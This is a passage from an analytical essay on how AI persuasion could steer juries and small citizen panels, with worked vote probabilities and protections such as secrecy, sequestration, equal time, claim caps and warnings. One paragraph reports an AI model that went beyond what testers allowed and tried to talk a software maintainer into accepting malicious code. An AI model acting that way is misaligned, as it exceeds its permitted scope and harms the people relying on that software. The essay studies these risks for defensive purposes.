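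All these figures treat a shift on an opinion scale as a shift in votes, but the two can differ widely. On the experiments' 0-to-100 scale, a member who moves from 10 to 23 still votes the same way, while one who moves from 45 to 58 changes sides. The example could therefore be too pessimistic about a body whose members hold firm views. It could also be too optimistic, since 48 percent of the participants who began opposed ended up in favour after talking to AI. If the same share of the body's 60 opponents switched, only 31 would remain and a majority veto would be very unlikely. Some participants would have crossed the middle of the scale without the AI, so the AI's own effect is smaller than 48 percent.

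Opinions and actions may also respond to different arguments. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* found no correlation between effects on attitudes and effects on actions. Giving people information was among the best ways to change their attitudes, but the least effective way to get them to sign a petition. The gap is probably smaller for members of a body, who have to vote anyway.

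A smaller shift of nearly 4 points, like the one in the US election experiment that PsyPost describes, would leave the chance of a veto at about 87 percent.

### Voting before the effect fades

A jury often votes within days of the closing speeches, and an assembly may vote on the last afternoon of its last weekend. An interested party that speaks to members on the final day therefore gets almost the full immediate effect. If the vote came five weeks later and the effect had shrunk from 13 points to 5, as it did in the experiment on college fees, the chance of a veto would rise from 24 percent to 82 percent. If the vote came five to ten months later and the effect had shrunk to 1.9 points, as Hackenburg and colleagues found, the chance would be about 94 percent.

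Persuasion of the public fades just as fast, which makes a large campaign even harder. An interest can't hold 38.5 million conversations on the eve of a referendum unless voters are already talking to its system. If it spreads them over several months, the early ones will have lost most of their effect by polling day, so it must talk to people again or reach many more of them. With a body of 100 members, it can hold all the conversations just before the vote, provided it knows the date.

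### When the other side is in the room

Most bodies hear more than one side. The table shows how the example changes if other advocates reach every member too. It assumes that opposing effects subtract from each other, except in the last row. The human advocate moves opinion by 8 points, as the champion debaters did in the experiments.

| Who speaks to every member | Members who would veto | Chance of a majority veto |
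|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 60% | 97% |
| A human champion for approval | 52% | 62% |
| An AI system for approval | 47% | 24% |
| An AI system for approval, a human champion for the veto | 55% | 82% |
| AI systems on both sides, with equal and opposite effects | 60% | 97% |
| AI systems on both sides, each converting the same share of the other camp | 56% | 85% |

In this example, a good human advocate cuts the chance of a veto from 97 percent to 62 percent when no one argues the other side. Replacing that person with AI cuts it by another 38 points. So about half of the total drop comes from hearing only one side, which could have happened to a council or jury long before AI. When both sides speak, a gap in quality between their advocates does much less harm than one side having no advocate at all.

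*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* finds that AI can loosen people's views but doesn't make them firmer, and the last row allows for this. If the finding holds in a body, the veto's advocate can't strengthen the support of the 60 members who already agree and can only try to win over the other 40. Suppose each AI system converts about 22 percent of the people who disagree with it. The veto camp then loses 13 members and gains about 9, which leaves 56. A camp that starts with a majority has more people to lose, so even a contest between equally good advocates moves the body toward an even split.

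There is some evidence that hearing the other side helps. In experiments by Costello and colleagues, an AI system promoted a conspiracy theory, and a later correction reversed its effect. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) tested three chatbots on 83 participants. Of those whose chatbot always disagreed with them, 59 percent changed their opinion, compared with 31 percent of those who had a balanced chatbot. But 33 percent changed their opinion even when the chatbot supported it, so much of this change was probably noise.

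In an election both sides also speak, but often to different people. An interest can talk unopposed to voters whom the other campaign ignores. The organisers of a small body can make sure that everyone who hears one side also hears the other, but they can't make the two sides equally good. The sides may not even be independent. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if both sides use the best AI systems, power may pass to the companies that supply them, because those companies decide which positions their models will argue for. An interest that influenced the supplier could weaken its opponent's advocate without addressing the body.

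### What members do to one another

Members of a deliberative body routinely answer one another's arguments before they vote, and their reactions can help or hurt an interest trying to steer the body. The public discusses politics too, but nobody brings voters together to do this.

*When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) had an AI system try to change people's eating habits, sometimes with a second AI agent playing a fellow listener. Participants who had first chatted with the fellow listener changed their attitudes much more if it gave in than if it held out. If it held out, they changed less than people who had no fellow listener. One member who visibly resists or gives in may therefore sway the rest of a small body in the same direction. The fellow listener was a program and the subject was food, so the result is weak evidence of how strong the effect would be among colleagues in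 a serious dispute.

Members may also be reluctant to repeat to the group what an AI system told them in private. Costello and colleagues asked participants to write mock social media posts after their conversations with an AI. People whom the AI had talked out of a conspiracy theory wrote noticeably different posts, while AI that promoted a theory had little effect on what people wrote. Members might repeat an argument for a bridge more readily, since it is less embarrassing than a conspiracy theory.

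Discussion also makes votes depend on one another, which the worked example ignored. Suppose the 100 members sit at ten tables, and at each table one person, on average no different from the rest, persuades all the others. Ten people then decide the outcome. The chance of a majority veto is about 63 percent without steering and about 31 percent after the 13-point shift. Steering makes less difference than it did among independent voters, but the body is much less reliable even without it. Real groups lie somewhere between these two cases, and the experiments with AI persuaders don't show where, because nearly all their participants talked to the AI alone.

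Tomaino's pilot studies give a reason to expect members to resist each other more than they resist a machine. Participants rated AI as harder to persuade than people, and many thought it had no real opinions or only fixed ones, so arguing with a colleague seems more worthwhile.

### Who would notice?

An interest that approaches 38.5 million people can't hide it. If one person in a thousand reported the contact, there would be about 38,500 reports. If it approached a body of 100 members instead, the chance of even one report at the same rate would be under 10 percent. Members of a protected body are surely more likely than ordinary voters to report an approach, as the juror in Minneapolis did, but they have to recognise it as an approach first.

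Getting caught is worse for an interest that targets a small body than for one that targets the public. Campaigning to the public is legal, and if a newspaper reveals that an interest used chatbots, the interest may suffer only some embarrassment. Secretly approaching a juror is a crime and can end the trial. Open use of AI may also count against an interest. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, described different kinds of campaign contact to 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain. In both countries, participants found contact by a chatbot less acceptable than contact by a human campaigner, and trusted the organisation behind it less. They also judged openly persuasive contact more harshly than informational contact. However, they only read descriptions, and a member of a deliberative body who has just had a helpful conversation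 with a chatbot may be more forgiving.

Knowing about a persuasion attempt can also weaken its effect. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that telling people a chatbot was meant to persuade them reduced its effect on all 60 issues in the experiment, by an estimated 2 points or more. *Just the Facts* found instead that forewarned participants changed their minds about as much as the others, though its experiment concerned conspiracy theories rather than policy.

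An AI system might also try to sway a veto body. The AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes a model that, while trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge, went beyond what the testers had allowed and tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source software project to accept malicious code. A maintainer decides which outside changes go into a program, and so acts as a veto body of one. The model did not need to change public opinion about the software, because it needed only the maintainer's consent.

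### Should members go without AI help?

If a body uses no AI, an interest can't steer it through an AI adviser. That would be an especially good channel, because members would trust the adviser and consult it often. If all 100 members used the same system, a single flaw or hidden instruction could shift all of them the same way. A member studying one proposal might question the adviser for hours, so the 1-point effect that Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla found among ordinary users is a poor guide to its effect on members.

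Banning advisers doesn't stop members from reading AI-written material. Hackenburg and colleagues' *The levers of political persuasion* found that 200-word AI messages had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation. In the example, an interest allowed only to send AI-written briefings would shift members by about 9 points instead of 13. The chance of a veto would then be 54 percent, compared with 24 percent after a 13-point shift and 97 percent with no shift.

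On the other hand, unassisted members may be easier to steer because an AI advocate can make more claims than they have time to check. An AI advocate made about 37 checkable claims in a typical conversation, and participants felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. If a member needs ten minutes to check each claim by hand, checking one conversation would take her more than six hours. An AI assistant could probably do most of that work in minutes. Members who relied on such assistants before they joined may not manage well without them. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that talking with AI made people believe less misinformation but built no lasting skill at spotting it.

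How bad this is depends on whether the advocate speaks to members together or one at a time. If it addresses the whole body, 100 members can divide the 37 claims among themselves and check each one twice in under half an hour. If it holds 100 private conversations, it makes up to 3,700 claims, many of them slightly different, and no member knows what the others heard. Checking 3,700 claims at ten minutes each would take about 600 hours.

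Leaving members without AI therefore makes sense if the body also limits the material they receive to what people can check. If interests may send in as much as they like, the ban mostly makes members less able to check it. An assistant is then the better choice, but only if neither side chose it and someone can test whether it treats both sides equally. Those conditions are hard to meet when the assistant's supplier may be the interest itself.

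The case against AI assistance is stronger when a body is meant to act as a check on people advised by AI, because members who checked claims with similar systems would probably miss the same errors.

### Steering the public first

An interest can also influence a body without contacting its members, because members drawn by lot bring the public's opinions with them. If a campaign had moved the public from 60 percent opposed to 50 percent before the draw, the chance of a majority veto would be about 46 percent before anyone spoke to a member. Guards and bans on contact begin after selection, so they can't prevent this, and the fairer the lottery, the more accurately the body reflects the shift.

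This route carries the same risk of exposure as any public campaign. It is more practical for someone who already has the public's attention, such as the company behind a widely used assistant. Eight weeks of covert steering at the rate Velez and colleagues measured would lower the chance of a veto only from 97 percent to 96. If the effect kept growing by a point every eight weeks, it would reach 6.5 points in a year, and the chance of a veto would fall to about 73 percent. There is no evidence that it would keep growing, and it might level off quickly, since the effects of single conversations fade. But nobody has run such an experiment for a year.

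Influence on the public adds to influence on members. If a campaign lowered public opposition by 5 points and an unanswered advocate then moved the members by another 13, the chance of a veto would be about 4 percent, compared with 24 percent for the advocate alone. Opposing speakers could undo some of the earlier shift, but they would have more trouble with beliefs that everyone in the room took for granted, because nobody would think to dispute them.

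Public distrust could affect members' decisions even without a campaign. Simon suggests in *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy* that careless use of AI by governments, parties and the news media may erode trust in them and so do more harm than AI persuasion. Members who distrusted every official source might veto a sound proposal. Some of South Australia's jurors rejected nuclear waste storage partly because they didn't trust the government to manage it.

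To avoid members who have already been steered, organisers could try drawing only from people who don't use AI. But as AI spreads, there will be fewer such people, and they will differ from everyone else in other ways. They would also still have heard the views of neighbours and newspapers that use it.

### Which target would an interest choose?

The best reason to think the small body is easier to steer is that better AI helps persuaders most when people have to listen. Better models make each conversation more persuasive, but they have done little to get people to start one. If that continues, AI's persuasive power will grow faster in the small body than among a public that can ignore it. Even a modest shift in the small body's views is useful to someone trying to influence it, while shifting opinion before a referendum usually helps only if it changes the majority.

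The best reason to think a small body is harder to steer is that organisers can control everything that officially reaches it, while nobody controls what reaches the public. Organisers can make every advocate speak in front of everyone, give the other side equal time, and slow the exchange down. Slowing it down matters because AI's advantage over coached champion debaters disappeared when researchers held it to a human's speed and length. Under those limits, an AI advocate is only about as dangerous as a very good lawyer, and courts already know how to deal with good lawyers. An interest with a popular product might do better to spend years influencing the public, so that the lottery tends to pick members who already favour it.

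On present evidence, a body is much easier to steer than the public if an interest can speak to its members privately, after everyone else, and without rebuttal. A body that hears both sides together, at a pace its members can follow, is probably harder to steer directly, though earlier efforts to sway the public can still affect it. Most real bodies fall somewhere in between. Councillors routinely take private meetings, while sequestered jurors almost never do.

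To narrow the uncertainty, researchers could draw several dozen panels from the same public and give them all the same question. Some panels would hear an AI advocate for one side, some would hear AI advocates for both, and some would hear only people. Each panel would then deliberate for a weekend and vote in secret, while a sample of the public heard the same advocates without deliberating. The most useful result would be how much of the 13 points remained after the weekend. If only about 3 points did, the body of 100 would still veto the proposal nine times in ten.

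## Which protections work, and do they hold against AI?

Courts have long protected jurors from bribes and threats, so most of the protections a veto body would need already exist in some form. AI makes it only somewhat harder to keep outsiders away from members, but much harder to keep members from getting outside advice, because a member can now get it on her phone without anyone approaching her.

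### Hiding who decides

An interest group can't bribe a member it can't identify. Athens assigned jurors to courts on the day of the trial, so a defendant couldn't know in advance who would judge him. Suppose a rich defendant had bribed 300 of the year's 6,000 jurors. A jury of 501 would have included about 25 of them. To expect a majority of 251 bribed jurors, he would have had to bribe about half the pool. The drawback was that jurors began the trial knowing nothing about the case, which is tolerable for a lawsuit that takes a day but much less so for a question that takes months to understand.

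Name-Correa and Yildirim calculate how much secrecy helps in a model where an official appoints experts who must all approve a project. In one example, the special interest's gain equals the public's largest possible loss, and experts' corruptibility is exponentially distributed with a mean of 25, so a few people are highly corruptible. If the experts' names are public, the official needs five of them to deter bribery. If she draws from a pool of at least 25 people and keeps her choice secret, she needs only one. To be sure of reaching that expert, the special interest would have to promise money to the whole pool, and it would have to pay everyone because anyone could claim to be the expert.

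Smaller pools need more secret members: two for a pool of 13 to 24, and three for a pool of 9 to 12. In these cases the official should announce how many experts she has appointed but not who they are. If the number is secret too, she will be tempted to save money by appointing fewer once bribery looks unlikely, and an interest that expects this has more reason to offer bribes.

Hidden names also help against an interest that wants a veto. Suppose 20 members are hidden in a pool of 1,000, any one of them can veto a decision, and 2 percent of people would sell their veto. A briber who approached people in the pool at random would find a member willing to sell about once in 2,500 attempts, compared with once in 50 if the names were public.

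Having to approach a whole pool of people makes bribery expensive, but it adds little to the cost of AI persuasion. At about 5 cents a conversation, an AI advocate could talk to 1,000 people for $50. The difficulty is getting them to talk. If one person in a hundred responded, a higher rate than Chen and colleagues got with their advertisement, a campaign aimed at a pool of 10,000 with 12 secret members would reach, on average, about a tenth of one member. Hiding the names thus leaves the interest in the same position as someone trying to persuade the public. This estimate of members reached is probably too low, because people who know they will vote on a subject pay more attention to it than their neighbours do.

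Trial courts usually publish more than this. Name-Correa and Yildirim note that the American public has a constitutional right to know who the jurors are, except where bribery, intimidation or harmful press attention is likely. Anonymity can also hurt the defendant, because jurors may take it as a sign that the court thinks he is dangerous.

Cryptography can hide the names even from the officials who run the lottery. Algorand, a blockchain designed by the cryptographer Silvio Micali and others, chooses the participants who confirm its transactions this way. Each participant combines a secret key with a public random number. The result is like a lottery ticket that only she can read, but anyone can check once she shows it. If she has won, she publishes her vote with the ticket. By the time an attacker learns who she is, her job is over, because the next step uses a new draw.

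Secret tickets suit quick, mechanical decisions better than a veto body, because members who never meet can't deliberate. The tickets protect honest members from unwanted approaches, but a corrupt member looking for a buyer could use one to prove that they hold a seat. In Name-Correa and Yildirim's model, a buyer has to pay everybody because nobody can prove membership.

### When part of the pool is already compromised

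A lottery also protects against an interest that has won over part of the pool before the draw. The table shows the chance that an interest controlling 30 percent of the pool gets enough members in a fair draw to decide the matter alone.

| Votes the interest needs | Body of 12 | Body of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| A majority (7 or 51) | 4% | 0.001% |
| A third (4 or 34) | 51% | 22% |
| One | 99% | Practically 100% |

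The 4 percent is the sum of the chances of drawing exactly 7, 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 compromised people. The chance of exactly 7, for example, is 792 × 0.3⁷ × 0.7⁵, or about 2.9 percent. A larger body gives much more protection under majority rule, some protection when a third of the members can block, and none when one member can block.

The protection also disappears quickly as the compromised share of the pool rises. With 45 percent of the pool compromised, a body of 12 has a compromised majority 26 percent of the time and a body of 100 has one 13 percent of the time. When more than half the pool is compromised, a larger body is more likely to have a compromised majority, because its makeup tends to be closer to the pool's.

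Bribery could hardly reach 45 percent of a large public. An AI system that many people consult every day might conceivably influence that many, although the eight-week experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla found only a very small effect from covert steering. A lottery therefore protects very well against buying people in advance, but poorly against a slow change in what everybody believes.

### Isolating members

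Even after outsiders learn who the jurors are, a court can sequester them, keeping them from outside contact until they decide, usually in a hotel under guard. Name-Correa and Yildirim treat sequestration as a way to lower the total harm an interest can credibly threaten. It works best against threats and bribes that come late, like the gift bag in Minneapolis, and does nothing about an offer that a juror accepted before the trial began.

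A less burdensome rule forbids private contact and undoes some of the damage afterwards. In *Remmer v. United States* (1954), the US Supreme Court held that private communication with a juror about a pending case is presumptively prejudicial, so the government must show that it was harmless. NAAG, the association of American state attorneys general, describes a later appeal by a defendant named Briscoe. Jurors had asked for help with video equipment during their deliberations, and an IT technician came into the room. The appeal court refused to set the sentence aside. Courts don't overturn a verdict for every stray contact, and if they did, few long trials would produce a verdict that stood.

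The presumption helps only if somebody reports the contact. North Carolina law therefore requires jurors to tell the judge immediately if anyone tries to communicate with them about the case, according to the UNC School of Government's *Jury Misconduct* (2025). Federal judges can use the Judicial Conference's *Proposed Model Jury Instructions* (2020) to warn jurors that companies, individuals and even foreign governments may try to manipulate them through fake accounts and targeted advertisements. Under the same instructions, the judge may ask jurors every morning whether they have learned anything about the case outside the courtroom.

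These rules were designed for outsiders who approach a juror, whereas a chatbot answers when a juror asks. In June 2026, during jury selection for a Georgia murder trial, a clerk told the judge that a prospective juror had asked ChatGPT about the case and shared the answer with others in the pool. The judge held that person in contempt, released everyone else and moved the trial to November (Court TV, *Murder trial postponed after juror asks ChatGPT about the case*, 2026). Nobody had tried to influence the jury, but the defendant, whose husband had died more than six years earlier, had to wait another five months for trial.

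Jurors did their own research long before chatbots, and strict warnings did not stop them:

- **Australia.** In a 2022 trial the judge had warned jurors at least 17 times not to do research, and a juror still took an outside paper into the jury room. In the ACT Courts' *Lehrmann No 5*, the judge treated the juror's assurance that nobody had used it with some scepticism.
- **Cheshire.** A former police officer researched the defendant while on the jury. Two fellow jurors sent the judge a note, and police then found searches on his phone and laptop for the defendant and for the Contempt of Court Act. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Former Cheshire Police officer jailed for researching a defendant* describes the case.
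- **Cardiff.** A juror looked up a newspaper article on joint enterprise, the rule under which several people can be guilty of one murder. An usher overheard him telling the others about it. The trial collapsed and he went to prison for four months, according to the Press Association's *Jail for Cardiff juror who did his own research into murder trial* (2025).

In the English and Georgia cases, the court found out because the juror talked. A juror who asks a chatbot a question at night and tells no one leaves no such evidence in the jury room. When the Federal Judicial Center (2014) surveyed American judges about social media, only 33 reported detecting any use by jurors during a trial or deliberations, and judges admitted that jurors are hard to police. The low number is as likely to be due to poor detection as to good behaviour.

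The National Law Review's *A New Threat to a Fair Trial* (2026) gives reasons to think chatbots are worse for jurors to use than ordinary searches. A juror who asks what negligence means gets a confident, legal-sounding answer that may apply the law of the wrong state or cite cases that don't exist. The court then has to find out which chatbot she used, what she asked, what it answered and whether the answer mattered. Nobody has reported a civil verdict overturned for this reason, though some cases have probably gone undetected, according to the article. It cites figures showing that 50 percent of Americans had used chatbots in 2026, up from 33 percent in 2024.

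The article advises lawyers to ask for jury instructions that ban generative AI by name. The Ninth Circuit's *1.15 Conduct of the Jury*, a model instruction for federal courts in the western United States, names Facebook, TikTok and five other platforms but doesn't mention chatbots. Its ban on any research surely covers them, but a juror who thinks of a chatbot as a kind of dictionary or calculator may not realise that using one is research.

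A veto body that promises to be unassisted would need stricter control than this. If one person in ten broke the rule, a body of 12 would contain at least one assisted member 72 percent of the time. That member would matter little if she changed only her own vote, but a great deal if she repeated what she read to everyone else, as the jurors in Georgia and Cardiff did. Organisers can easily take members' devices for a weekend, but taking them for a year would drive away most people with jobs and families and leave a body less like the public. Organisers could perhaps let members learn for several months under ordinary rules and isolate them only for the final arguments and the vote, when the effects of persuasion would have the least time to fade.

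### Controlling what members hear

Selective briefing is dangerous mostly because advocates have private access to members and no one answers them. A body can deal with both problems by requiring every advocate to speak in front of all members and the other side to answer. The *Constitution of the Athenians* describes water clocks that gave the two sides in a lawsuit equal time. In the worked example of a body of 100, an unanswered AI advocate lowered the chance of a veto from 97 percent to 24 percent, and a good human opponent brought it back to 82 percent.

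Equal time works only if both sides have a speaker. A contractor will pay someone to speak for a bridge, but perhaps nobody will pay someone to speak against it. A body that reviews dull proposals needs a budget to appoint an opponent and a way to choose one the contractor hasn't influenced. This is one of the more expensive protections, because a serious opponent has to spend as long on the material as the proposer did.

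Limits on length and speed deserve more attention because of AI. When Hackenburg and colleagues held AI systems to a human's length and pace, the systems lost their lead over coached debaters. This suggests that a body that caps each side's submissions would remove the advantage AI gets from making more claims, but the experiment used one-to-one chats with strangers, and nobody has tested such a cap on a group that deliberates.

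A cap on factual claims can be set at the number members are able to check. Suppose nine members hear two sides, each limited to 20 claims, and checking a claim by hand takes ten minutes. If two members check each claim, that is 80 checks, or about an hour and a half per member. Without the cap, checking everything would take days, and members would trust whichever side sounded more thorough.

The cap doesn't stop an interest from using AI to draft hundreds of versions of a short submission and sending the one that works best on test readers. Picking the best of many drafts made chatbots more persuasive in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. The cap also favours simple positions over complicated ones. Saying that a bridge is safe takes one line, while explaining an engineer's doubt about its foundations might take twenty pages. Members could be allowed to ask for more on a particular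 point, as judges do, so that they decide where the extra length goes.

### Warning members

Governments have mostly tried to protect people from AI persuasion by telling them when they are dealing with AI. The EU's AI Act has required chatbots to disclose this since August 2026. The evidence that disclosure reduces persuasion is poor. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested short AI-written policy messages that were credited to an expert AI model, credited to a human expert, or left unlabeled. The messages moved opinion by 9.74 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, even though nearly everyone believed them. The data came from about 1,600 Americans in 2024, and older participants did react more negatively to the AI label than to the human one (Hedrih 2026, *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages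 doesn't stop people from believing*).

The label may fail because it contains little news. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 1,500 British adults talked with a chatbot that argued for a policy. Even without a label, 98 percent or more knew they were talking to an AI, and almost 30 percent of people who saw no label remembered seeing one. The researchers varied only what people learned before and during the chat:

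| What people saw | Average shift in opinion |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.6 points |
| A prominent "AI-generated" label | 13.1 points |
| The label, plus the chatbot's aim and its instructions | 6.3 points |

People who knew the aim argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative. They didn't become noticeably angrier, so the warning seems to have made them think harder. The researchers caution that the effect may weaken once people get used to such warnings, and that a campaign could lie about its purpose.

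A body can issue its own general warning about AI persuasion instead of relying on the campaign's honesty. Orchinik and Rand's *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* tested such a warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. In a few sentences, the warning told people that AI systems can sound confident, that someone may have instructed them to persuade, and that they may present one side selectively. Warnings cut the change in people's opinions by 48 percent. Adding the position the AI would argue for to the general warning had no detectable additional effect. People's overall trust in AI did not fall significantly, so the warning apparently didn't work by making them dismiss everything AI says.

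Halving the unanswered advocate's effect on members, from 13 points to 6.5, would raise the chance of a veto in the body of 100 from about 24 percent to about 73 percent. A warning takes a minute to read, far less time than the other protections here take. But it leaves a substantial effect in place, and forewarning made little difference in *Just the Facts*.

Warnings may also make people resist true arguments. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) selected 2,144 Americans who believed something that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control is beneficial or that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT, instructed to stay truthful, then tried to talk them out of it. Before the conversation, some participants read that the system's training data favoured the party they opposed, and saw a picture of OpenAI's chief executive,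 Sam Altman, with one of that party's politicians. This warning reduced persuasion by 28 percent. Among those who saw it, 22 percent gave up the belief entirely, compared with 34 percent of those who received no warning.

That warning was about bias against the reader's party, which makes it more provocative than Orchinik and Rand's, and it slightly lowered trust in AI chatbots generally. It also shows how an interest could misuse this protection. If an honest adviser's evidence hurts the interest, then instead of rebutting the evidence, the interest can tell half the members that the adviser belongs to the other party. This would be harder if an official had to read out the same neutral warning about every source before anyone spoke.

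Labels may still be useful for letters and comments, as opposed to conversations. A board member who reads 20,000 emails wants to know how many came from real constituents, and the chatbot experiment didn't test that situation.

### Asking two panels

Organisers could draw two panels from the same pool, keep them apart and give both the same question. The protection this gives depends on how they combine the answers. Suppose an interest has a 10 percent chance of steering any one panel, its chances with different panels are independent, and a panel that nobody steers decides correctly.

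| Rule | Interest forces a wrong veto | Interest prevents a right veto |
|---|---|---|
| One panel | 10% | 10% |
| Either panel can veto | 19% | 1% |
| Both panels must veto | 1% | 19% |
| A third panel settles disagreements | 2.8% | 2.8% |

If an interest has an independent 10% chance of steering each of two panels, and either panel can veto, then an interest that wants the proposal to pass must steer both, which has a 1% chance of happening. An interest that wants a veto needs to steer only one, which has a 19% chance. Requiring both panels to agree on a veto swaps these figures. Adding a second panel by itself therefore lowers the risk on one side and nearly doubles it on the other. Letting either panel veto is a good tradeoff when the decision can't be undone and a wrong veto would only cause delay.

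Adding a third panel reduces both risks. The interest then needs at least two of the three panels, and its chance of getting them is 2.8 percent (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³). Organisers rarely have to pay for the third panel, because it is needed only when the first two disagree, which happens 18 percent of the time in this example.

This calculation assumes that the panels are independent, and AI threatens that assumption more than any other. Suppose that 4 of the 10 percentage points in each panel's chance of being steered come from a source that steers every panel at once, such as an assistant that the whole public consults or an expert who briefs all three. The chance of steering at least two of three panels then rises from 2.8 percent to about 5 percent. If all 10 points came from a common source, extra panels would add no protection. Organisers should therefore give the panels different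 experts, facilitators and staff, which costs more than filling more seats.

Comparing separate panels also provides a rough warning of capture. Two panels of 100 drawn from a public in which 60 percent oppose a proposal will usually cast similar numbers of votes against it. Chance alone would produce a gap of more than 14 votes less than one time in twenty. A wider gap would justify an inquiry even if no member had confessed. Real panels would differ more, because members who deliberate influence one another, so organisers would need harmless trial runs to learn how large a gap is normal.

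### Secret votes or open ones?

Secret voting makes a decision harder to buy, as in Dal Bó's model, but it also makes a bribe harder to detect. If the public can't see the votes, it can't connect a member's new house to a record of always siding with one contractor.

When approval requires every member to agree, a secret ballot helps against bought vetoes but gives little protection against bought approvals. The approval itself proves that each member voted yes, so a buyer can pay them all with confidence. Vetoes are easiest to buy in this kind of body because one member's objection is enough, but the buyer can see only that somebody objected, not who, so several members might claim the money.

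After scandals over vote trading, figure skating's governing body stopped showing which judge had given which mark and had a computer choose at random which marks counted. Name-Correa and Yildirim cite this as a real example of hiding who decides. However, economist Eric Zitzewitz later found that the advantage skaters got from having a judge from their own country on the panel rose slightly after the change. Secrecy made vote trades harder to enforce, but it also kept outsiders from checking individual judges, which seems to have mattered at least as much.

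Requiring members to justify their votes is a partial remedy. In Name-Correa and Yildirim's example of a body that needs 20 members, 5 are enough if defending a harmful approval is three times as bad for each member as the harm itself. One would be enough if it were 19 times as bad, though writing a report is unlikely to be that unpleasant. They also find that requiring written reasons before the vote deters bribery at least as well as requiring them afterwards, because a member then does the unpleasant work even if the others reject the project and the bribe is never paid. AI undermines this protection because it can write a plausible justification for nearly anything in a few seconds. To preserve it, members would have to defend their reasons aloud to people who may ask questions.

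Publicity can also frighten honest members. In September 2026 a Massachusetts judge declared a mistrial in the case of Lindsay Clancy, who is charged with murdering her three children, after eleven jurors were ready to clear her of criminal responsibility and one was not. *Lindsay Clancy's attorney asks judge to investigate the lone juror* (Casey, 2026) reports that her lawyer asked the court to question the juror about alleged phone use during deliberations and to obtain a record of his calls and texts on those days. Nobody has accused him of wrongdoing, and he said that he had no doubts. A court would use an inquiry like this to catch a juror who had been bribed or had consulted a chatbot, but it can also put an honest dissenter's name in the national news and lead strangers to ask for his phone records. People who hear about such cases may hesitate to cast the only vote for a veto.

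Delaying publication can partly ease the conflict between secrecy and transparency. A body could keep its members' names secret until it decides, then publish them with the evidence they received and several years of their financial records. It would never publish individual votes, but an auditor bound to secrecy could compare them with members' bank accounts. Members could still face revenge once their names are published, so this arrangement protects them better against bribes than against threats from someone willing to wait.

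What interests do is easier to make public than what members do. Software can store every word an AI advocate writes, whereas an official can't record everything a lobbyist tells a councillor over lunch. A body could admit AI advocates only through a channel that keeps the full text, shows it to the other side at once for reply, and publishes it after the vote. An interest that wanted to tell different members different things would then have to reach them some other way, which the ban on private contact would cover.
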